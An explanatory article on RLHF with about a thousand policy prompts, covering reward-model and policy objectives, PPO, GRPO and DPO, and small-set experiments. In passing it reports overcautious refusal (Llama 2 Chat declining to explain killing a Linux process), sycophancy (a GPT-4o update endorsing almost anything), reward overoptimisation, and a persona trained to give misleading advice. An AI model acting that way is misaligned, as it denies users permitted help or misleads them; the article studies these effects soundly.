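# RLHF on about a thousand prompts, and reusing the prompts that trained the reward model

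## Where prompts enter RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it first learns only to continue text from the internet. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, shows how a model at that stage, Llama 3.1 405B, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a list of dated events. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, including RLHF, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped. It is hard to write a formula for the better reply, but most people can pick it when they see both, and RLHF turns such choices into a training signal.

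A prompt is the text the model responds to, which may be a question, an instruction or a conversation so far. RLHF uses prompts at several stages, and having few of them has quite different consequences depending on the stage.

### The stages and their prompts

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a family of assistants called InstructGPT, and the textbook treats this recipe as canonical. It begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to 12,725 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom sent it instructions.

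Reward modelling comes next. For each of 33,207 reward-modelling prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers sampled from the models. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so there are far more comparisons than prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer changed to return a single number for any prompt and answer, used as a stand-in for human judgement.

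In policy training, the fine-tuned model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model under training is the policy, and each answer sampled from it is a rollout. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,144 unlabelled policy prompts, all from customers.

The labelling money goes into supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. Policy prompts don't need labels, so a team only has to find them. A team with a thousand policy prompts is therefore more likely to be short of suitable requests, or to have chosen to reuse the reward model's training prompts, than to have run out of money for labels.

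Practice differs on whether training stages may share prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's account of training a family of reasoning models, describes strictly separating the prompts for supervised fine-tuning from those for reinforcement learning, so that the policy cannot fall back on memorised answers. In *Lecture 2* of the course accompanying the RLHF Book, Lambert says some overlap between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can be useful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took prompts for training the policy from the reward model's comparison data, with the answers removed.

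### The reward-model loss

The reward model learns from pairs. Take a prompt x, an answer y_c that a labeller chose and an answer y_r that the labeller rejected. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, use a notation that keeps the prompt sets apart, and they write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}_R}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y_c)-R_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

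Here R(x, y) is the score, D_R is the set of labelled comparisons, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If both answers have the same score, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 50%, and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

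The prompts are in D_R, and everything the reward model learns about human preference in this stage comes from those prompts and the answers sampled for them. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the loss contains no comparison between answers to different prompts. Adding 5 to every score for a single prompt leaves the loss unchanged. If an answer to a cooking question scores 3 and an answer to a coding question scores 1, the scores are therefore poor evidence that the cooking answer is better.

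### The policy objective

Policy training maximises

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_\pi,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[R_\psi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. D_π is the set of policy prompts. It holds no answers, since the policy π_θ supplies them afresh. The reference model π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from which policy training started, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from it. For one rollout, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes that answer than the reference model does; the average over rollouts is the divergence.

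The KL penalty is weaker protection in practice than its formula suggests. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, so a rollout that the policy had made about 22,000 times more likely (a log ratio of 10) lost 0.2 points of reward. Bai and colleagues used 0.001. Their divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty under 0.1 points, and they suspected that they could have done without it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's follow-up, gives an objective with no KL term.

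Ouyang and colleagues average the reward and the penalty over the same policy prompts, D_π, so neither term is computed on any other prompt. What the policy does on other prompts depends on how its changes generalise, and if D_π has a thousand members, those other prompts include nearly everything a user might send. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with 31,000 prompts, when their early policies got worse at public language tests such as reading comprehension. They dealt with it by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text, using eight times as many examples as there were rollouts.

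### How PPO, GRPO and DPO use prompts

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), one step of reinforcement learning starts with a batch of prompts. The current policy generates complete answers to them, and the system records the probability the policy assigned to its output. A reward function scores each answer, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than expected. The algorithm then updates the policy's weights to make answers with positive advantage more likely, and the updated policy answers the next batch of prompts. The algorithms differ mainly in where the expectation comes from.

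Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, compares each answer's reward with a prediction from a second network, the value model, so one rollout per prompt is enough. PPO also limits each update. With the InstructGPT setting, once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its recorded value in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. PPO can use the same rollout for several updates, and Bai and colleagues used each one up to four times. A PPO run can repeat prompts, rollouts, or both.

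Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value model. The policy answers each prompt several times, and the expectation is the average reward of that group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model samples four answers to one maths problem and only one is right. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, for example of whether the final answer matches, so the rewards here are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing at that step. The instruction-following stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* filters out such prompts for this reason.

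A reward model's scores rarely tie exactly, but they can be very close. When the scores in a group differ by only a hundredth of a point, dividing by their standard deviation makes the advantages as large as those of a group whose scores spread over several points. The policy then learns from differences that may be only noise in the reward model. Subtracting the group's mean, however, removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt that the pairwise loss does not determine.

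Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with both the reward model and the rollouts. It keeps the pairwise loss but puts in place of the score β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference model does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}_R}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

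The average runs over D_R, the labelled pairs, so DPO has no separate policy prompts. In a DPO run on a thousand prompts, all thousand are labelled, and a second pass reuses exactly the same answers. When Ivison and colleagues trained DPO and PPO on the same five preference datasets, PPO, which also learned from the answers it generated during training, scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks.

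### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Overfitting is improvement on the training prompts that does not carry over to new prompts of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting in their reward model. When they trained it for more than one epoch (one pass through the training set), its loss on validation comparisons clearly worsened. Those comparisons came from users absent from the training data, so the reward model had learned particulars of its own examples. Their supervised models' validation loss also worsened after one epoch, but human ratings kept improving with more epochs, so a worse validation loss does not necessarily mean a worse model.

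Overoptimisation occurs when the reward-model score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The reward model is an approximation fitted to limited data, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores high, including answers that score high by mistake. Bai and colleagues describe early policies that told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they showed any displeasure. These replies did very well on harmlessness but made the assistant much less useful.

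Overfitting by the policy can be detected by having the same reward model score the policy's answers to held-out prompts, which were not used in any of the training. That test can miss overoptimisation, because the flaw is in the reward model itself. Finding it takes human judges or an independent scorer, which is cheaper. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. They call this gap overfitting to that reward model, but it fits the definition of overoptimisation better, because both models were scoring the same policy. They also warn that the two models may share some errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence of quality.

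A run can both overoptimise the reward model and overfit its training prompts. Suppose a policy is trained on a thousand travel questions with a reward model that overrates long bulleted lists. The policy learns to write these lists, and it also learns an opening line that scores well for one question about Lisbon. The lists will appear in answers to new travel questions and raise the score there too, so the overoptimisation generalises. The Lisbon line doesn't raise the score on other questions, so learning it is overfitting.

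### How small a thousand is

Documented runs give a sense of scale. Besides the runs already mentioned, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports the settings of a GRPO run that trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. In the table, a "visit" is one appearance of a prompt in a training batch.

| Run | Reward | Policy prompts | Rollouts per prompt |
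|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | Reward model | 31,144 | 1 per visit, about 8 in all |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 (Bai and colleagues) | Reward model | 137,000 collected and 369,000 model-generated | 1 per visit |
| Qwen3-4B on maths, 2026 (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*) | Verifiable | About 17,000 | 8 per visit, about 28 by step 460 |
| Instruction-following stage, 2026 (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*) | Verifiable | At most about 23,000 in the updates | 16 per visit |
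| Multi-domain stage, 2026 (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*) | Verifiable | At most about 9,000 | 16 per visit |

Some of these figures are calculated. InstructGPT's policies trained on 256,000 rollouts, or an average of 8.2 per prompt. The two upper limits for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* come from multiplying its batch size of 128 prompts by about 180 steps and about 70 steps.

The table's 2022 rows are old, and its 2026 rows all use automatic checks, so it has no current prompt count for training against a learned reward. The closest count is from 2024, when Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from preference datasets that they had cut to at most 60,908 examples. For Tülu 3, also from 2024, Lambert gives about a million prompts each for supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and 10,000 to 100,000 for reinforcement learning, where he notes that data are scarcer. A thousand policy prompts is a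 tenth of the low end of that range.

At 128 prompts a step, a thousand prompts last eight steps. A run as long as the instruction-following stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* would go through them about 23 times and sample about 370 rollouts from each. If InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts had come from a thousand prompts, each prompt would have had 256 rollouts instead of 8, which is about thirty times the repetition for the same amount of training.

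Repetition may add little even when it does no harm. In the Qwen3-4B run, training accuracy rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps. By then the run had drawn only 6,400 prompts from its 17,000, so most of them were new to the policy and memorised answers cannot explain the rise. Accuracy levelled off at 50–54% after about 150 steps, a little over one pass through the set, and was 50% at step 460. Part of the gain came from learning to finish, as the share of rollouts without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. This run used checked answers, whereas a reward model's score can keep rising after real improvement has stopped.

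Repeating a policy prompt is still less harmful than repeating a labelled pair, because the policy produces a new answer and receives a new score each time. The InstructGPT settings reflect this difference, with one epoch for the reward model and roughly eight for the policy. It is less clear how long this advantage lasts. Bai and colleagues observe that RLHF tends to reduce the variety of a policy's answers, and once a policy answers a prompt in much the same way each time, repeating that prompt adds little new training signal.

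## How much a thousand prompts can change behaviour under a learned reward

### Counting answers instead of prompts

A thousand prompts can support a long training run, because the policy writes new answers to them every time. If it answers each of 1,000 prompts 16 times per epoch for 20 epochs, the reward model scores 320,000 answers, more than the 256,000 in InstructGPT's policy training. At 128 prompts a step, the run takes about 156 steps, so the policy that writes the answers in the twentieth epoch has changed since the first.

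The figure of 320,000 overstates how much the policy can learn, probably because answers sampled for the same prompt have a lot in common. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained GLM4-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, using PPO and a learned reward. They varied the number of answers per prompt from 1 to 16 while keeping the number of updates the same. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average score on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge was 50.7 before PPO, 52.3 after PPO with four answers per prompt, and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 53.5 with four answers and 53.6 with sixteen. Quadrupling the answers therefore raised the average by at most 0.7 points, and performance on AlignBench, a test of chat quality, dropped when they increased the number to sixteen.

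What the policy learns from these answers depends on how many prompts push it in the same direction, because every update changes weights that the policy uses for all prompts. The table compares the example run, which makes 20,000 visits to prompts, with a run that visits 20,000 different prompts once each. Both runs use the same imaginary reward model. It gives higher scores to long answers on most prompts, to correct unit conversion where a prompt calls for it, and, by accident, to the Lisbon opening line from the earlier travel example.

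| What the reward favours | 1,000 prompts, 20 epochs | 20,000 prompts, 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers, on 90% of prompts | 18,000 visits to 900 prompts | 18,000 visits to 18,000 prompts |
| Correct unit conversion, on 0.5% of prompts | 100 visits to 5 prompts | 100 visits to 100 prompts |
| An opening line, on one Lisbon question | 20 visits to 1 prompt | 1 visit to 1 prompt |

Both runs push equally towards longer answers. If each visit to a prompt pushes about equally hard, the number of distinct prompts hardly matters for a trait that most prompts reward, but it does matter for the Lisbon line, which is reinforced twenty times as much in the smaller set.

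Unit conversion gets little signal in either run, but with the small set the policy could also earn the reward by memorizing five answers instead of learning a method. The first correct answers may also come slowly. If the policy converts correctly in one answer out of a hundred, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing a correct answer. In groups without one, the reward model still scores some wrong answers higher than others, perhaps for their tone, and GRPO's normalization makes those differences count as much as larger ones would. Some skills will be missing from the set. If one user request in 2,000 needs a certain skill, a random sample of a thousand requests has a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

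### Which traits spread

The traits most likely to spread are those a reward model can reward in almost any answer, such as length, format, tone and readiness to refuse. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert compares three open models before and after DPO on the same 16 prompts. Before DPO, the answers tended to be a single block of prose. Afterwards, they gave the same facts but started with a definition, followed by headings and numbered lists. He says training rewards length more than any other surface feature, because average users prefer longer answers and find them more thorough and trustworthy.

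The RLHF Book gives part of the explanation. RLHF scores the whole response, so the model learns what a better answer is like rather than particular words. According to the book, this is why RLHF generalises far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning.

Refusals can spread to prompts where they make no sense. In 2023 Llama 2 Chat, Meta's assistant, declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, because it would not help to harm "any other living being". The request had little in common with a dangerous one except the verb. Lambert blames an overcautious period of development more than RLHF itself, which seems fair, but the example shows that a trained refusal can depend only loosely on what a prompt asks.

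Tone spread in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training used a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model endorsed almost anything, including one user's statement that they felt like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew it after three days.

These examples come from large commercial and research projects. They are good evidence about which traits spread, but they don't show that a small prompt set is enough to spread them.

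### SuperHF: a small fraction of the prompts

In *SuperHF*, a Stanford course project from about spring 2023, Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford report significant results from a small fraction of their 144,911 prompts. Their best run used at most 2,000, or 1.4%. They used filtered fine-tuning, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. For each prompt in turn, a language model with 1 billion parameters wrote a batch of answers, apparently 32, and a ready-made reward model scored them. The researchers then fine-tuned the language model on the best answer. In all, the run fine-tuned it on about 2,000 answers, picked from roughly 64,000.

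The average reward rose throughout training. One prompt asked what to put in a friend's fridge to make it stink. The original model replied that you can put in anything you want, which scored 0.016 on a normalised scale. By the time training reached that prompt, after 323 others, the model refused, saying that it is wrong to hurt others. This reply scored 0.563, while a polite refusal written by one of the researchers scored 0.361.

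By the end of the run, the model was filling its answers with thanks and good wishes. The last prompt was about how tourists pay for things in countries with other currencies. The answer had one line of useless advice and a goodbye, then repeated wishes to take care until it reached the length limit. Each prompt seems to have appeared only once, so the model had not trained on this question before answering it, and the cheerful ending had spread to new prompts. The mix of prompts may have encouraged the habit, since about 56% of them came from two datasets concerned with harmful requests, where a warm but evasive reply is often a good one.

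The trained model scored lower on three alignment tests than the instruction-tuned model it started from. Helpfulness fell from 0.627 to 0.559, honesty from 0.770 to 0.705 and harmlessness from 0.638 to 0.534. Chatain and colleagues suspect overfitting to a relatively small reward model. "Overoptimisation" is a more accurate term, because the reward kept rising on prompts the model had not seen before.

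They also tried PPO with the same data and reward model, in nine runs with various settings. The reward stayed flat or fell, and some answers became one word repeated over and over. The PPO was probably badly tuned, so these runs are weak evidence about reinforcement learning on few prompts. The filtered fine-tuning result is more useful, though it comes from one small model trained without repeating prompts.

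### Assistant character

Work on assistant character is a cleaner test of whether traits spread, because the researchers choose the trait in advance and can look for it afterwards. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave eleven personas to three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The personas included sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

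The first stage was DPO. A larger model received about ten statements describing the persona and an instruction to embody it, then wrote the chosen answers. The model in training answered the same prompts without those statements, and its answers became the rejected ones. The prompts were those in LIMA, a set of about a thousand examples, plus others written to bring out each persona.

The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 transcripts that the model had generated after DPO. Of these, 10,000 were answers to ten prompts, such as a request that the model write a long biography of itself, with a thousand answers to each prompt. The other 2,000 were conversations between two copies of the model. Maiya and colleagues found the conversations far more varied than the answers, and say that including them made model collapse less severe, a loss of quality that can follow when a model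 trains on its own output.

One of their tests used 500 prompts from a dataset not used in training. The original model answered each prompt in its ordinary voice, the user asked to hear more, and the trained model wrote the next reply. A classifier then predicted which of the eleven personas had written that reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.09.

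| Model | DPO only | DPO and supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

In most cases, DPO alone carried a persona over to unfamiliar prompts, even straight after a reply in a different voice. Training also affected traits that the persona descriptions did not mention. When the fully trained models could choose which of two traits to display, they chose the desired traits more often and traits that naturally oppose them less often.

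A character trait can affect performance on tasks that look unrelated to it. The malicious persona's description included an instruction to give plausible but misleading advice, so its DPO data contained subtly wrong answers to LIMA questions. With this persona, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Maiya and colleagues report that the benign personas hardly changed general ability, and most of their figures agree. However, the persona devoted to human flourishing lowered Qwen's score by 7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, and raised it by 11 points on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

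This evidence applies only partly to RLHF on a thousand prompts. The model learned by imitating a stronger model's answers, which are a richer signal than a reward model's score. The experiment also used only one method of choosing prompts, so it doesn't show whether two hundred prompts would have worked as well or ten thousand would have worked better.

### Forty-five animals

Image generators provide an analogy with far fewer prompts. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on prompts naming 45 common animals. They used online reinforcement learning, in which the model produces new outputs throughout training. The learned reward came from an existing predictor of aesthetic quality, trained on 176,000 human ratings of images. After 20,000 images, or about 440 per animal, the average score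 for pictures of a wolf had risen from 5.95 to 6.63 on a scale of 1 to 10.

The researchers then tracked the score on 38 animals and 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and chairs, that were not in the training prompts. The model generalised very well to the new animals and less well to the objects. It had mainly learned a style. Its pictures had changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, and it could draw a toaster in that style too.

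In another experiment, Black and colleagues combined the 45 animals with three activities and rewarded images that matched the prompt. The original model never produced a dolphin riding a bike, and they point out that training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there would have been no successful images to reward. Images for the prompt improved because other animals on bikes were easier, and what the model learned from them carried over to the dolphin. A hard prompt in a small set can therefore make progress if related prompts need the same skill. This favours a thousand closely related prompts over a thousand scattered ones, which might include each skill only once.

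The analogy is limited because the same predictor supplied the reward and measured generalisation. The test therefore shows that the improvement in score carried over to new subjects, but not whether people would have liked the pictures better. Drawing a named animal is also a much less demanding task for an image model than answering a user's question is for an assistant.

### Varying the number of prompts

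These experiments all used small sets, and none compared sets of different sizes. The closest comparison for language models is in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which describes online reinforcement learning against a reward model on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts, with 15 epochs per run. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, here with a correction for length. MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems.

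| Policy prompts | Training iterations | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 34.8 | 76.4 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 61.2 | 79.2 |

Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the model's MATH500 score by 4.8 points from a starting score of 71.6, compared with 7.6 points for 5,000 prompts. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, were about as high with 1,000 prompts (83.5) as with 5,000 (82.3). Chat quality, however, was still rising steeply at 5,000 prompts.

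The comparison can't show whether a thousand prompts are too few for good chat, because the run on 5,000 prompts also had four times as many iterations as the run on 1,000. *Where and What to Reward?* acknowledges that this does not separate the effect of data from that of compute. A run on the same thousand prompts for about 60 epochs would have helped to separate them. The extra prompts would have been unnecessary if that run had reached 61 on AlpacaEval 2, and essential if it had stalled near 35.

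As of October 2026, no published study seems to have varied only the number of policy prompts, from about a thousand upwards, under a learned reward, while keeping the reward model, the kind of prompt and the amount of training the same. Several studies come close to this.

Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 policy prompts and tested the policy during PPO training on them. Performance on maths and programming improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the reward kept rising. They recommend a moderate number of high-quality prompts for policy training. Their result suggests that fewer than 200,000 prompts are enough for most of the benefit. It is weaker evidence about repeating prompts, because the quick early gains came from prompts that were new to the policy. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by researchers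 at ByteDance, likewise reports that adding prompts did not improve results.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that its online algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 human choices between answers to match ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. The saving is in labels for the reward model, so the experiment does not show how many prompts the policy needs.

Researchers run online reinforcement learning on sets of this size when they have a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of criteria for judging the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes training on 980 dental examples with 8,672 criteria, or about nine each. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the policies trained on 4,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by experts, and a separate language model judged the answers. Rubrics should help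 with the weak signal for rare skills, because a polite and well-formatted answer that leaves out the required facts will miss most of the points.

Neither rubric experiment compares prompt sets of different sizes. *MetaRubric* has the weaker design because it ran each configuration only once, and with so few prompts, random variation between runs could easily be mistaken for an effect. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* averages over five runs and tests on the remaining 1,000 HealthBench prompts. These are a random sample of the same collection, so the test can detect overfitting but not a failure to generalise beyond health.

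The reward model also affects skills that the prompts don't exercise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares online runs with different reward models. A weaker reward model made the policy worse at benchmarks other than chat, whereas a strong one could preserve those scores and improve chat. Harder and more conversational prompts also brought larger gains. Results from one set of a thousand prompts may therefore not carry over to another set or another reward model.

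Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and a thousand prompts may change a larger model less. When Hou and colleagues kept the reward model at 32 billion parameters and increased the policy from 9 billion to 200 billion, the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% to 1.9%.

### LIMA and Lambert's objection

The best-known claim that a thousand examples are enough comes from *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) and concerns supervised fine-tuning. *LIMA* proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a small set of good examples should be enough.

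In the RLHF Book, Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks. He argues that the change is not superficial, but that higher chat scores do not always bring better performance on harder tasks, which he gives as the reason Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. He also points to reinforcement learning on maths problems, after which base models write long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of reasoning tests. That evidence comes from training on problems whose answers are checked, where researchers have used as little as a single example. For preference training, Lambert cites Tülu 3, whose DPO stage improved maths, coding and instruction-following as well as chattiness.

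Lambert and Zhou's group disagree less than it seems. Lambert's theory is that the base model determines the vast majority of what the final model can do, and that post-training draws out those abilities. They disagree mostly about how much ability there is to draw out and how much training that takes.

The results in *Where and What to Reward?* fit Lambert's view somewhat better. Chat quality kept rising, and the maths score went up after training on a thousand chat prompts, presumably because the policy became better at using mathematics it had already learned. If alignment taught only format, chat quality should have levelled off early and chat training should have done little for maths. The larger runs also used more iterations, which makes the chat result hard to interpret but doesn't affect the maths gain at a thousand prompts.

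LIMA's thousand examples also aren't equivalent to a thousand policy prompts. Each LIMA example includes a carefully chosen answer, and those answers are the only guidance the model gets. With policy prompts, the guidance comes from a reward model, which may have learned from far more than a thousand prompts, as InstructGPT's did. A team that trains its reward model on the same thousand prompts as its policy doesn't have human judgements from that wider range of prompts.

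## What very small sets do when answers can be checked

Researchers have studied training on small prompt sets most closely with maths problems, where a program checks the final answer against a known one, so training needs no reward model. The smallest sets contain a single prompt.

### One example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, which gave 1,024 answers per step. Runs lasted up to 2,000 steps.

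Training on one geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a random set of 1,209 problems that included this one also gave 73.6%. The average over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the one problem and to 35.9% with the larger set. Training on two problems gave 74.8% on MATH500, but the standard error on 500 questions is about 2 points, so the difference means little. For each run, the researchers reported the saved version of the model with the best average on the test benchmarks, out of as many as 100 versions. This inflates the trained models' scores somewhat, but it can't account for a gain of 37 points.

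Most choices of problem worked well. Wang and colleagues trained on each of fourteen problems separately, and twelve raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points. A problem with a wrong answer key added 18 points, and one that the model could almost never solve added 9. Wang and colleagues note, however, that training on one problem may need more computation than training on many. Ranking the problems also took a preliminary run on all 1,209.

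The run on 1,209 problems is at least as relevant to anyone with about a thousand prompts. It used 128 problems a step, so its first 1,000 steps were about 106 epochs. Test accuracy improved during those steps and then levelled off, although the policy still hadn't learned all the training problems after 2,000 steps. A run on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, reached an average of 36.7%, only 0.8 points higher than the run on 1,209 problems despite using about six times as many.

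### After the example is solved

Another problem asks for the wind speed, given the wind's pressure on a sail, and the last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The policy was solving it almost every time before step 100, but its average score on the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

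This is surprising because GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero when the whole group is right. Wang and colleagues attribute it to an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours spreading probability over more tokens. The bonus keeps the answers varied, so the policy still makes occasional mistakes. If one answer in a group of eight is wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right answer gets +0.38, so even a rare mistake gives a strong training signal. Without the bonus, test accuracy hardly improved after step 150.

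The policy eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million rollouts, its answers to that problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. With the geometry problem, this happened after about 1,800 steps. Answers to test questions stayed readable, and at step 1,860 the policy trained on the sail problem still scored 74.0% on MATH500. By comparison, each prompt gets only 320 rollouts in the earlier example of twenty epochs on a thousand prompts.

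### Learning to finish an answer

Most of the improvement came from better-formed answers. A final answer counts only if it is in a marked box, and just 60% of the untrained model's answers to MATH500 contained a box. About 40% of the model's answers ended in repetition, which may have kept it from reaching a result.

To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues ran the same training but rewarded any answer in a readable box, right or wrong. Training on the sail problem with this format reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the answer had to be correct. The format reward thus produced 29 of the 37 points gained with the correctness reward. Training on the set of 1,209 problems gave 65.0% with the format reward and 73.6% with the correctness reward, so formatting explains a similar share of the gain from a thousand prompts.

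When the researchers reduced the sail problem to its last step, the bare cube root, training on it gave 65.4% again. Training on the full problem, which takes several steps to set up and solve an equation, gave 7 points more, and that gain is harder to attribute to format. The full problem seems to have taught the policy to work through a problem, or brought out an ability it already had, which a format reward did not do.

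### One designed question

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked in *One Sample to Rule Them All* whether training on one question could also improve answers outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, for 140 steps. Each step used 128 copies of the question with 16 answers per copy, for a total of about 287,000 rollouts. Some of the questions they tried came from MATH, and strong language models wrote new ones that combined several sciences.

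The best of these asks how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. Solving it takes biology to count the bonds, chemistry to find their energy and physics to find the energy of a photon. The table shows accuracy in three subject areas and the average over all eight the researchers tested.

| Training questions | Maths | Physics | Biology | Average of eight areas |
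|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| About 8,000 from MATH | 37.2 | 12.8 | 31.4 | 19.5 |
| 1,389 selected from MATH | 38.0 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| One prealgebra question | 38.0 | 17.4 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
| The DNA question | 38.3 | 20.6 | 54.2 | 30.8 |

The selected set in the third row comes from an earlier project and contains problems whose rewards during training followed the average of the whole set. Training on it worked better than training on all 8,000 problems, which suggests that a well-chosen thousand can be enough for this kind of training.

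These averages probably overstate the gain in reasoning. The science area is all multiple choice, and many questions have ten options, so guessing should score around 10%. The untrained model scored 0.0% and the model trained on all of MATH scored 6.5%, presumably because both often failed to give an option letter. On the full versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, training on the DNA question raised scores from 30.3% to 37.6% and from 16.8% to 21.7%. These gains of about 7 and 5 points are respectable for one training question, but much smaller than the 24 points in the table.

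The advantage over the MATH set looks real. Li and colleagues repeated both runs three times, and the average over all benchmarks was 28.2% for the DNA question and 24.6% for MATH, with a spread of less than a point for each. MATH scored slightly higher on MATH500 itself, 73.0% to 71.7%. Wang and colleagues found something similar on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, where their geometry problem raised the score from 48.0% to 55.8% and the 1,209 maths problems lowered it to 42.2%. Training on many problems of one kind may fit the policy more closely to that kind of answer.

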